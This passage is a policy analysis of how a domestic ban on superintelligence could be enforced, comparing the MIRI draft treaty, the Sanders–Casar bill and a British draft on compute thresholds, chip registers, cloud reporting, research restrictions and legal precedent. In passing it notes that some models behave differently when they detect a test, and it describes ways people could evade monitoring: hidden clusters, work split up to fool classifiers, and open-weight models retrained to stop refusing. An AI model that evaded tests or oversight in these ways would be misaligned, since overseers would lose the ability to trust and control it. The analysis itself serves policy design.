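The MIRI draft sets lower limits than the Sanders–Casar bill. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Developers could do smaller runs without reporting them. The draft would also prohibit post-training runs above 10^23 operations on existing models. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. These limits are strict even by the standards of 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit on training runs.

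By the arithmetic above, sixteen chips need five years to reach 10^24, but Scher and colleagues estimate two. They assume the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which doubles an H100's speed, and that they average 50% of that speed. Legislators should plan for the shorter time, since anyone breaking the law would choose the fastest method. The same sixteen chips pass 10^22 in one to three weeks, so a small laboratory could use unregistered chips to carry out a run that requires approval. The draft leaves that gap because it is mainly meant to stop larger runs.

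The longer a secret training run could plausibly last, the smaller the clusters the state must register. To prevent any unregistered cluster from reaching 10^25 operations within two years, the limit would have to be about 400 chips, assuming 16-bit numbers and 40% of rated speed, or 160 chips under MIRI's assumptions. A register that supports the Sanders–Casar threshold would therefore have to start at around 100 chips to leave some margin, but American proposals have started about a thousand times higher.

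### From the factory to the owner

Governments can count new AI chips fairly easily because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three firms dominate the market for the special memory they need. A law could require sellers to report each chip's serial number and buyer, and buyers to report any resale. The United States could start its register with Nvidia's sales records, and Britain could start with those of its importers.

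Chip shipments can already be tracked through manufacturers and distributors. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) graded dozens of monitoring tools by how ready they were, and gave this one the top grade. But sales records show who bought a chip, and the buyer may no longer have it. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China despite American export controls. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes allegations that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Diverting chips within the United States would be easier in one respect, because they would not have to pass through customs.

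Chips sold before the law took effect are a bigger problem. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers them much harder to track than new ones. It helps that most AI computing power still sits in relatively few large data centers, but Barnett points out that the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total. If a country with two million chips lost track of 1% of them, anyone who gathered the missing 20,000 could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about two weeks.

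The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some chips to report their location. A server at a known location could send a chip a message and time the reply to limit how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. This can show that a chip is not in China, but not whether 3,000 chips that different companies in Texas bought are now in the same building.

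The Chip Security Act would also leave out chips that stay in the United States, which matter most to a domestic ban. The version before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), covers only chips sent to a foreign country or moved within one. Commerce would have a year to impose the location requirement and could choose among several methods, including audits of the buyer's site, so location signals might never become compulsory. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would shorten the deadline to 180 days and have Commerce study tamper prevention and ways to verify what chips are doing. That study would be more useful to a domestic enforcer than the location rule.

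Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act. The House committee approved it by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, named it as one of three chip bills likely to join the defense bill that Congress passes every year. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, but the final text was not yet out. The Commerce Department has also been tightening its own rules. In mid-November it released one to close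 a loophole in its controls, according to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026).

People in the industry disagree about whether location checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia, a member of that association, privately told him it could build location checks (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account still deserves some weight, because a company facing a costly mandate has little reason to exaggerate how easily it could comply.

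### Registering large clusters

The United States briefly required companies to report their largest computing clusters and AI models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, covered any cluster in a single data center that could perform 10^20 operations a second, and any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The Commerce Department collected the information under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government question industry about its capacity. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would make the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the rule was final.

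Mitt Romney and four other senators from both parties had introduced a bill to impose a similar duty a month earlier. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) used the same 10^20 figure for data centers and would have imposed fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to comply. It lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

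Reaching 10^20 operations a second takes about 100,000 H100s. A data center slightly below that threshold could finish a training run of 10^25 operations in three days without its owner reporting anything, and a cluster of 2,900 chips is far below it, at a thirty-fifth of the size. The senators were concerned with models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but such a data center could reach that level in only a month. Owners would also have had to report only the facility's location and their own names. Officials would have learned from the register where the big data centers are, which is mostly public knowledge, but nothing about the chips inside.

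MIRI's register would be much more detailed. Within 120 days, each government would have to list the location, type and number of chips in every cluster above the 16-chip limit, along with how the chips are connected and their serial numbers where they exist. It would have to update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. Broken chips would stay on the list until an inspector certified their destruction, because an owner could otherwise report working chips as scrap. The limit also covers the clusters' total memory and the speed of the links between machines, so that owners could not avoid it just by spreading chips around a building.

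Some owners would hide their clusters, so the state also needs a way to find unregistered ones. Satellites can pick out sites with more than 10,000 H100s by their substations and waste heat. A cluster of 2,900 would draw four or five megawatts including cooling, about as much as a factory, and could sit inside an ordinary industrial building. For smaller clusters, Scher and colleagues would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, inspections and tips from insiders. They expect authorities to find clusters of more than 10,000 on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within a hundred days, but they allow two years for the rest. No government has tried to meet these planning targets. The hundred-day target matters most for a 10^25 threshold, and it covers clusters of a size that they say is hard to detect.

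Sanders proposed a blunter approach on March 25, 2026, six months before the superintelligence bill. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws to make AI products safe, share their profits with workers and protect communities near the sites. A facility would count as an AI data center if it drew more than 20 megawatts and had the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. It would also count, at any size, if its owner used it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee without a co-sponsor. Like the superintelligence bill, it will lapse in January unless it passes first.

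Twenty megawatts would power about 13,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^25 operations in three weeks. The moratorium would not affect training in existing data centers, so it would not enforce a ban by itself, but it would help indirectly by keeping the number of places to inspect from growing. The bill would also let the energy secretary inspect sites, demand documents and publish quarterly reports on each one. The reports would have to cover water, noise, emissions and wages, but not how many chips a site has or what they are used for. If those two items were added, the reports would serve as something like a compute register.

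### What cloud providers know

Many developers rent chips instead of buying them. A register of owners would list Amazon's or Microsoft's data centers but not who was using them, so a ban also needs to make cloud providers identify the customers who rent computing power, much as banks have had to identify theirs for decades.

In January 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department proposed a similar rule, but only for foreign customers. American cloud companies would have had to verify these customers' identities and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office. The reporting requirement rested largely on Executive Order 14110, which Trump later revoked. The identification requirement rested on a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021. The U.S. Senate bill of 2024 would have required chip sellers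 and cloud companies to collect a foreign customer's name, internet address, real owners and place of use. Under either proposal, an American company could have rented 3,000 chips for a forbidden run without its provider having to ask or report anything. A domestic ban would have to cover domestic customers, which is politically harder.

ControlAI's draft British law would let ministers designate chip suppliers and cloud companies as regulated providers, starting with those that have a large share of the national supply. Each would keep a list of all its customers, how much computing power they received and, "so far as is known to the provider", what it was for. That wording gives providers a reason not to ask customers what they are doing. Designated providers would also have to file regular reports naming every customer that receives more than a certain share of their capacity. Any provider,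 designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was using its chips for an offense under the Act.

A customer's share of a provider's chips is a poor test of whether the provider should have to name that customer, because providers differ so much in size. If ministers set the threshold at 1%, a company with a million chips would not have to name a customer who rented 9,000 of them, enough to reach 10^25 operations in about a month, while a company with 500 chips would have to name one who rented six. Ministers could still ask the larger company for its full customer list, but they would need some reason to do so.

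An absolute threshold would work better, and cloud companies already have the data to apply it because they bill by the hour. Even at an H100's full rated speed with 8-bit numbers, 10^25 operations take at least about 58,000 chip-days. Requiring providers to report every customer who used more than 50,000 chip-days in two years would therefore catch any run of that size on H100s from a single provider. For faster chips, the law would have to convert the figure into H100-equivalents. A start-up that rents eight chips for two years uses fewer than 6,000 chip-days and would not be reported.

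A bill for chip-days can show that a customer could have done a forbidden run, but not that it did one. The customer might have used the same hours for a weather model or to answer its own users' questions. A provider's bill also doesn't show whether the customer split the work with other providers or rented from a foreign cloud, so those cases need separate rules.

### Reports of planned runs

The developer knows the purpose of a training run, so the law can require it to file a report before the run starts. The European Union has a version of this rule. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, but they can keep training while they wait for an answer. Executive Order 14110 also asked for reports of planned training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and it too let developers train without waiting.

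Under the MIRI draft, a developer planning a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would first hand over all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the total compute. Inspectors at the site would check that the code used only methods from an approved list, and training could begin only after they had agreed in writing. They could later ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities worried them. The draft requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve each run, but a domestic law could give the job to one agency.

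Requiring developers to report planned training runs is useful even though a developer that intends to break the law will not comply. If the law requires a report for every run above a certain size, prosecutors can charge a developer over an unreported run without proving what the model can do. Honest developers also benefit, because a dated approval is good evidence that they were not reckless. The weak point is the developer's estimate of the run's size, because a developer that planned a run of 9 × 10^24 operations and liked the results might be tempted to continue for another week. The law would therefore have to treat an extension as a new run.

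### Telling training from inference

A register and a customer list do not show whether a large cluster is training a new model or serving an existing one to millions of people. If the state cannot tell the difference, it has to trust the operator or switch the chips off, which would also end uses the ban is supposed to allow.

Training has a recognizable pattern. Thousands of chips work on the same model and have to combine their results every few seconds, so heavy traffic passes between them at regular intervals, and their power use often rises and falls together. In inference, small groups of chips answer separate requests, and little data passes between the groups. Meters on the network cables and the power supply can detect much of this without reading the data. An agency could also limit the bandwidth between groups of chips. They could still run a model, but large-scale training would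 be very slow.

During reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time running the model on practice tasks, much as they would run it for customers, so a meter might misclassify a large post-training run as ordinary service. Scher and colleagues describe research on verification as "nascent", and they base their confidence about network traffic on the algorithms of 2025.

A stronger check is to repeat some of the work. The operator logs what each group of chips did and saves copies of the model along the way. Inspectors choose some stretches at random, run the same code on the same data, and compare the results with the saved copies. A small sample can be enough. If 5% of the log entries are false, the chance that 60 random checks miss all of them is 0.95^60, or about 5%. The method only tests work the operator has declared, so inspectors would also have to check that the log accounts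 for all the chips' time. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, an unexplained tenth of that time would be enough for a training run of 10^25 operations in less than ten months.

All of these methods assume that inference is harmless. MIRI's draft states that assumption openly, because in August 2025 MIRI did not think that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence by themselves. That is no longer safe to assume, because the research that Anthropic has handed over to its models runs on inference. Even if an inspector confirmed that a data center was doing no training, thousands of copies of a model might be designing its successor there. To rule that out, inspectors would have to look at what the models were working on, which is far more intrusive than measuring traffic. They would also have to monitor much smaller clusters because, as Barnett notes, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000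 chips to train can run on a few.

### Checks on the site and on the chip

Inspectors can count the chips in a building, seal the racks, install cameras and read the meters. Similar monitoring already exists in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant, and meat companies may not slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is present. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites around the world. Barnett and colleagues gave data center inspections their top grade for readiness, so the main obstacles are money and trained staff.

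Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, noticed that the Chip Security Act refers only to "periodic" audits, and objected that an owner who knows the date of an inspection can remove incriminating equipment beforehand. A few unannounced visits would probably deter more violations than regularly scheduled ones. Permanent inspectors would be better still at the largest sites, where a forbidden run could finish in days.

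Checks built into chips would require fewer people. A chip could keep a tamper-proof record of its work, block connections to clusters above a certain size, or stop working unless it received a fresh license every few weeks. None of these mechanisms was close to ready in 2025, when Barnett and colleagues gave them their lowest grade, meaning they lacked even working prototypes. The MIRI draft cites an estimate of two to five years to develop versions that could resist a capable government. Companies would be less able to defeat the checks, so a domestic enforcer might be able to use simpler versions sooner. For instance, a software update could add location tracking to chips already in use. Owners could decline the update, but fewer would if it also included essential security fixes.

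Security specialists object that any such feature gives attackers a way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even location checks could compromise the systems that depend on the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the bill explicitly does not require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That is a good answer for a bill about smuggling, but not for a ban based on MIRI's draft, which lists remote deactivation among the tools that inspectors might use. A criminal or foreign intelligence service that gained control of remote deactivation could shut down hospitals and banks along with AI companies. Until someone shows that it can be made secure, inspectors and seals look like the safer choice, though they cost more.

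### Privacy, trade secrets and ordinary users

Monitoring would burden AI companies most. Their training code and data are among their most valuable secrets, and the MIRI draft would require them to show both to officials before every monitored run. The data may also contain medical records or private messages. Under the draft, officials could read the material at the company's site, but their access would be logged and they could not take any storage device away. An inspector could still remember a good idea and later go to work for a competitor. A domestic law could make former inspectors wait before joining the industry. It could also let companies deposit an encrypted log that officials could open only with a court's permission.

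A government could also use these records for other purposes, such as finding out which newspaper or opposition party had rented computing power. ControlAI's draft guards against this by allowing officials to use the information only for their work under the Act and for prosecuting offenses under it. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse some features of their scheme, but they argue that superintelligence would put far more power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That argument may persuade readers who already expect superintelligence soon but will do little to persuade others, while a limit on how officials may use the data protects both groups.

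The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that location checks on chips protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. That is plausible for a signal that shows only roughly where a chip is. Customer lists and records of what chips are doing reveal much more.

For most cloud users, the effect depends on where the law sets its threshold. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, a reporting line of 50,000 chip-days would affect only customers who spend millions of dollars. With MIRI's threshold of 10^24, the line would have to be about 5,000 chip-days, which a customer with sixteen chips uses in less than a year. That would bring in university departments and small companies with no interest in superintelligence. They would face some paperwork, and some might have to move their own chips into a monitored data center and use them remotely. The draft does not describe this as a great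 burden, because so many organizations already rent their computing that way. The burden could be greater for a hospital that keeps its chips on the premises to protect patients' records.

These costs would grow as algorithms improved. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, sixteen chips could within five years do as much in 100 days as 2,900 can today. At the fastest, they could reach that point in about fifteen months. The state would have to keep lowering its thresholds until they covered home computers. Scher and colleagues are not sure that anyone could monitor those, and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable", so their draft also restricts research into more efficient training.

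## Restricting research on algorithms

Because algorithms keep improving, a ban on training runs above 10^25 operations would allow more capable models every year, even if the state knew the location of every chip in the country.

How quickly the threshold would wear out depends on the rate of progress. Barnett's range runs from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 each year, and Ho and colleagues put it at about six in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). The gains multiply. If the yearly factor is g, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today will take

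10^25 / g^t operations after t years.

The table shows this calculation for three years. It also shows how long the training would then take on 16 H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility under MIRI's draft treaty. The last column shows how soon legislators would have to cut the threshold to a tenth of its initial level to keep it equally strict.

| Yearly gain | Operations needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s | Time until a tenfold cut |
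|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4 × 10^23 | 22 months | 25 months |
| 6× | 5 × 10^22 | 12 weeks | 15 months |
| 60× | 5 × 10^19 | 2 hours | 7 months |

Sixtyfold gains may not last for three years, but even the middle row would be a serious problem for an enforcer. A run that now needs 2,900 chips for 100 days would take twelve weeks on equipment that fits in a closet and isn't on any register.

The real decline might be slower under a ban. Companies made their past gains while they were free to expand their experiments, and a ban would end that freedom. Some gains also depend on scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites work showing that several of the most important innovations help by different amounts in small and large training runs. If they help less in small ones, someone with 16 chips would not get the full benefit.

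Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. At a threefold yearly rate, that is almost two years of progress from one paper, and a regulator who reviewed the threshold once a year would have had no warning. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer, which a limit on training compute does not restrict.

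Congress could write into the law a threshold that falls by a factor of six each year. After four cuts it would be below 10^22 operations, the level under which MIRI's draft requires no report. The law would eventually forbid a model that forecasts the weather, even though such a model does not become more dangerous when language models take less computation to train. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI "for more than a few months".

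The September 3 summary of the American bill does not mention any restrictions on research into algorithms. Sanders and Casar would forbid people to "develop or deploy" superintelligence, and a researcher who publishes a more efficient way to train models does neither. The British draft goes further. It would ban intentionally working on an "accelerant", which seems to include a large enough gain in training efficiency.

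### What counts as restricted research

Restricted research is AI research that a law forbids or places under supervision because the work would advance capabilities or weaken enforcement. In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues list four types: better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training at scattered sites or getting around the compute thresholds, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. Officials could extend the list beyond the machine learning behind today's models to other approaches, such as copying the structure of the brain, if those looked likely to lead to superintelligence.

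An agency would sort this work into two kinds. "Controlled" research could continue under state supervision, subject to review. "Prohibited" research would be illegal, as would funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. The draft treaty lets the agency decide which work belongs in each group and move the boundary later, so a chip designer could not tell from the treaty alone whether a new design required supervision or was illegal. An American statute would have to give the agency more guidance, as Congress did for the drug rules that the Supreme Court upheld in *Touby*.

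Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would stay legal if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". That exemption would have been hard to apply to the transformer. Google researchers introduced it in a 2017 paper on translating between languages and trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight chips much weaker than an H100. An official reviewing the plan beforehand would have seen a small project on a harmless application.

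Even faster training methods, which the rule is meant to restrict, can be hard to classify. MIRI's text covers methods that would "dramatically reduce" the compute needed for superintelligence, and most improvements are small. A method that trains any language model with 10% less compute is hardly dramatic, but twelve such improvements in a year would reduce the compute needed to 28% of what it was (0.9^12), a faster decline than the lowest estimate of yearly progress. The law would have to supervise small gains as well, or judge each one together with everything researchers had found since the law took effect.

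Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, could produce restricted results by accident. A scientist studying how a model stores facts might discover that half of one component does nothing, and that removing it makes the model faster and more accurate. MIRI's definition depends on what the research would do, so her result could be restricted even though she was working on safety. The British offense depends on intent, so she would be innocent at least until she started looking for similar improvements. MIRI's draft would partly solve this problem by having each country set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. A domestic law could add that anyone who reports a discovery within, say, 30 days and stops developing it commits no offense. Without such a rule, the ban would deter people from doing interpretability research, which might eventually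 make the ban unnecessary.

Research on AI chips is hard to separate from research on other chips. A design that halves a chip's electricity use does not change how many operations a training run takes, but it makes a secret data center harder to find. The same idea might be used in a processor that helps a car recognize pedestrians. Scher and colleagues note that today's AI chips are distinguished by their large high-speed memory and their circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, so a law could restrict designs above certain limits on both without restricting the car's processor. They suggest checking designs at the few software companies and the handful of factories that advanced chip designers depend on, which make chip research the easiest kind to supervise.

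A research ban seems hardest to justify in mathematics. Training consists largely of multiplying grids of numbers, so a mathematician who proves that computers can do this in fewer steps might make every model cheaper to train. The proof might also be useless on real chips, as many similar results have been. Nobody can tell when it is published, and the mathematician may have no interest in AI. If the law were based only on effects, whether she had broken it would depend on what strangers did with her theorem years later. It would be better to keep the proof legal and apply the law when someone builds it into a program for training general-purpose models.

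### How much research the state could see

In 2025 Barnett studied the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. Scher reports that developing about half of these innovations took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. In total computation, that is around 10^21 operations, which eight H100s can perform in less than four days. Eight of these chips cost about $250,000 in 2025, too much for a hobbyist but easily affordable for a university department. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

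The other half of the innovations needed more. People who build large models report that many ideas work well in a small experiment and fail in a big one. A laboratory with eight chips can therefore produce a long list of promising ideas, but to find out which of them matter it has to test them on a larger cluster, which is easier to detect. It is not publicly known how much a shortage of chips holds back research at the leading companies, and studies of automated research disagree about it. If large tests are essential, a state enforcing a ban can control research mainly by controlling big clusters, but otherwise it has to watch people.

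By this standard, the Sanders–Casar threshold is far too high to limit research. A company could test new methods in runs of 9 × 10^24 operations without entering the paused tier, and save the best ones for when the pause ended. MIRI's draft largely addresses this by requiring any run above 10^22 operations to use methods from an approved list.

Enforcers would have fairly few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical. Attendance at the main AI conferences is about 70,000, and tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Enforcers could keep track of individual staff at the top companies, but not of everyone with basic knowledge. Barnett and colleagues gave their top grade for readiness to tracking key researchers, and a middle grade to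 defining the forbidden research and to monitoring what researchers do.

Most researchers would probably obey a criminal ban, and investors would leave the field. Scher expects effort on frontier AI research to fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, then with effort at 10%, a sixfold yearly gain would shrink to 6^0.1, or about 1.2. After three years, a threshold of 10^25 would have to fall only to about 6 × 10^24, instead of 5 × 10^22.

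Progress might not slow that much, because researchers in a crowded field duplicate a lot of each other's work. If progress fell with the square root of effort instead, the yearly gain would be about 1.8 and the threshold would have to fall to about 2 × 10^24. That would still help the enforcer a great deal. But Scher's estimate assumes an international agreement. If only one country had a ban, researchers elsewhere would continue to publish, and anyone in that country could read their papers.

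### Checks designed for research

Scher lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying limits on AI research. Some are ordinary police and intelligence methods, such as whistleblower programs, interviews and search warrants. Others apply to the research itself and would mostly cover organizations that have declared themselves, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or a university laboratory in a related field.

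The most promising of these is code review. An AI system would read all of a declared organization's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report to inspectors only what they need to know, such as that a program contains a new training algorithm, so the organization's other secrets would stay confidential. Inspectors would have to be sure that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave automated auditors their lowest grade for readiness. The basic tool exists, since software companies routinely use AI reviewers to find bugs and security flaws, but detecting a breach of the law is harder.

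False alarms could also overwhelm the inspectors. Suppose a company's engineers make 10,000 changes to their code in a week, one of which breaks the law, and the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Inspectors would have to check about 100 legal changes to find the illegal one, assuming the reviewer had flagged it. They could manage that at one company but not at a thousand, which is another reason to define restricted research narrowly.

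Under a registration rule, researchers would file their plans before starting, as medical researchers already do when they propose experiments on people or test new drugs. Registration would mainly stop honest researchers from breaking the law by accident. It would also make it hard for dishonest researchers who skipped the process to claim they had misunderstood the rules. Research plans are less informative than the product plans that companies would have to submit under the American bill, because scientists often don't know what they will find. For example, an official might approve a study of translation that leads to an advance as important as the transformer.

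Reviewing research before publication gives officials more information, because the result is already known. Scher would have researchers in high-risk fields submit their results before publishing, and software could quickly clear the harmless ones. Computer scientists would have to change how they work, because they often develop code publicly from the start. This kind of review also raises the most serious legal problems, because it stops people from speaking until an official agrees.

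Inspectors could also look for the results of secret research in two other ways. A violator with a few hidden chips will eventually want to use a new method on a large cluster, and most large clusters would be under supervision. Inspectors could therefore examine the training code there for methods that nobody had published or registered. They could also test new models for abilities that the declared compute doesn't explain. If a company trains two models a year apart with the same number of operations and the later one is much better, someone has improved the algorithm or the data. Such a test could justify an investigation but would not prove an offense, because researchers cannot yet predict well what a given amount of compute will produce, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

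An even cheaper option is for a company to have five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement that it is doing no restricted research. American executives have had to sign similar statements about their companies' financial reports since 2002, and they face criminal penalties for lying. A company determined to break the ban would find five people willing to sign, but a large company might struggle to keep them all quiet.

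### When AI does the research

These checks assume that humans do most of the research, which is already becoming less true. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that Anthropic has handed over about a quarter of its research to its models and has warned that AI may be able to improve itself without human involvement sooner than expected. Scher thinks AI may do a large share of AI research, or even all of it, by the time an international agreement takes effect.

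Today a secret project needs both chips and rare experts. Once AI can replace the experts, the project needs only chips, and the experts' scarcity no longer helps the enforcer. The estimate that a ban would cut research effort to 1–10% also becomes less reliable, because it depends largely on people's fear of punishment. A company's managers would still be afraid, but one reckless person with enough chips could use AI to do the work of a large research staff.

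Reading the output of an AI agent that works alone raises far fewer objections than reading every message a human scientist writes, which would be extraordinarily intrusive. Inspectors could run a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on users' requests to AI systems and the systems' output. Many companies already do this to catch requests for help with weapons. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the list of forbidden uses, but hard to prove to an outside inspector that the monitoring covers everything.

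Users might also disguise the work, for instance by splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. Many ordinary requests resemble restricted research. A student asking for help with an assignment on neural networks and an engineer training a model to detect card fraud both use its vocabulary. A classifier strict enough to catch a disguised project would block many of these ordinary requests.

An alternative is to make AI models refuse to help with algorithmic research. Developers already publish rules for how their models should behave, and Barnett and colleagues gave a rule against such help their top grade for readiness. The rule would work only while the developer controls the model. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can train it to stop refusing.

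Legislators could also try to prevent models from becoming good at AI research. Scher suggests capping computer code at perhaps 5% of a model's training data and requiring the model to score below a set limit on tests of AI research. The cap would allow a trillion tokens of code for a model trained on 20 trillion tokens. It would probably make models worse at programming, which would cost the software industry a good deal. A low test score also would not prove that a model lacked the ability to do AI research.

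The bigger problem is that some existing models can already do some of this work. Barnett estimates that the leading open-weight models are around one terabyte, small enough to fit on a cheap portable drive. He thinks developing a dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can verify that every copy is gone. For existing models, the realistic options are to monitor how people use them on large clusters and to guard the unreleased ones closely.

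Congress has so far moved toward measuring self-improving AI. At the end of August, MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026) reported on the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican. Under the bill, federal evaluators would test whether a new model can do AI research alone. They could also ask companies for internal figures, including how much research work no person had reviewed, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. The sponsors present the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. But evaluators could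 ask for these figures only under testing agreements between the government and the companies, while a ban would need a power to demand them from everyone.

A proposal reported in June 2026 for a five-year moratorium on AI building AI would stop the activity that the House bill only measures. Human researchers would still be free to improve algorithms. Even at the lowest estimate of threefold improvement a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 3^5, or 243, by the end of the moratorium. The moratorium would also need to define how much AI help counts as building. Almost every programmer at an AI company now uses an AI assistant, so a literal ban would halt nearly all their work. If the ban covered only research with no human involved, companies could easily comply by having someone approve each stage without reading it. The British draft's test of "material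 autonomy" has the same weakness, so a court would probably also want evidence that the person approving the work had actually reviewed it.

### Publishing an idea and running an experiment

MIRI's draft would forbid teaching or publishing prohibited research, and American courts would be more likely to strike down that part than any other. The First Amendment protects scientific publication. Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing instead of punishing them afterward. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government argued that national security was at stake.

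The nearest precedent for a research ban is nuclear secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined "restricted data" as all information about making or using atomic weapons, except what officials decided was safe to release. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document.

The government tested this power in *United States v. Progressive* in 1979. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, based on public sources and interviews. A federal judge, Robert Warren, ordered the magazine not to publish, explaining that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Other writers then published much the same information, the government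 dropped the case, and the article appeared. No higher court ruled on whether information can be born secret.

Warren's order gives some support to limits on research, because he accepted that a great enough danger justifies stopping a magazine from publishing an article. But it is a weak precedent. It was a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge, and the facts favored the government more than they would in most AI cases. The state had built the bomb in secret and controlled most of the knowledge, whereas private researchers developed modern AI largely in public. The danger of a hydrogen bomb is also known, while a paper showing how to make training 10% cheaper would add a little to a risk that experts disagree about. The government would have a stronger case against publishing a method that cut the cost a hundredfold, but officials would have to recognize the method before anyone else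 did.

Cryptography is a closer comparison, because it also involves mathematics and computer code. Until 1996 the United States treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, the government told him he needed a license. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeals court judges held that source code, the form in which people write programs, can be protected expression. They struck down the licensing rules because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no quick way to get a court ruling. The full appeals court withdrew that decision and agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again.

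A different appeals court reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online for his students. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But they added that code also makes a computer do things, and that a court may consider this when the government cites national security. They sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were valid. On this reasoning, a published training program would have some protection, though less than an essay describing the same method.

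Running the program, however, is conduct, and no general right to perform experiments prevents governments from regulating it. They already license laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A law can forbid a training run of 10^25 operations on the ground that the resulting model would be dangerous, and enforcing it doesn't require suppressing ideas.

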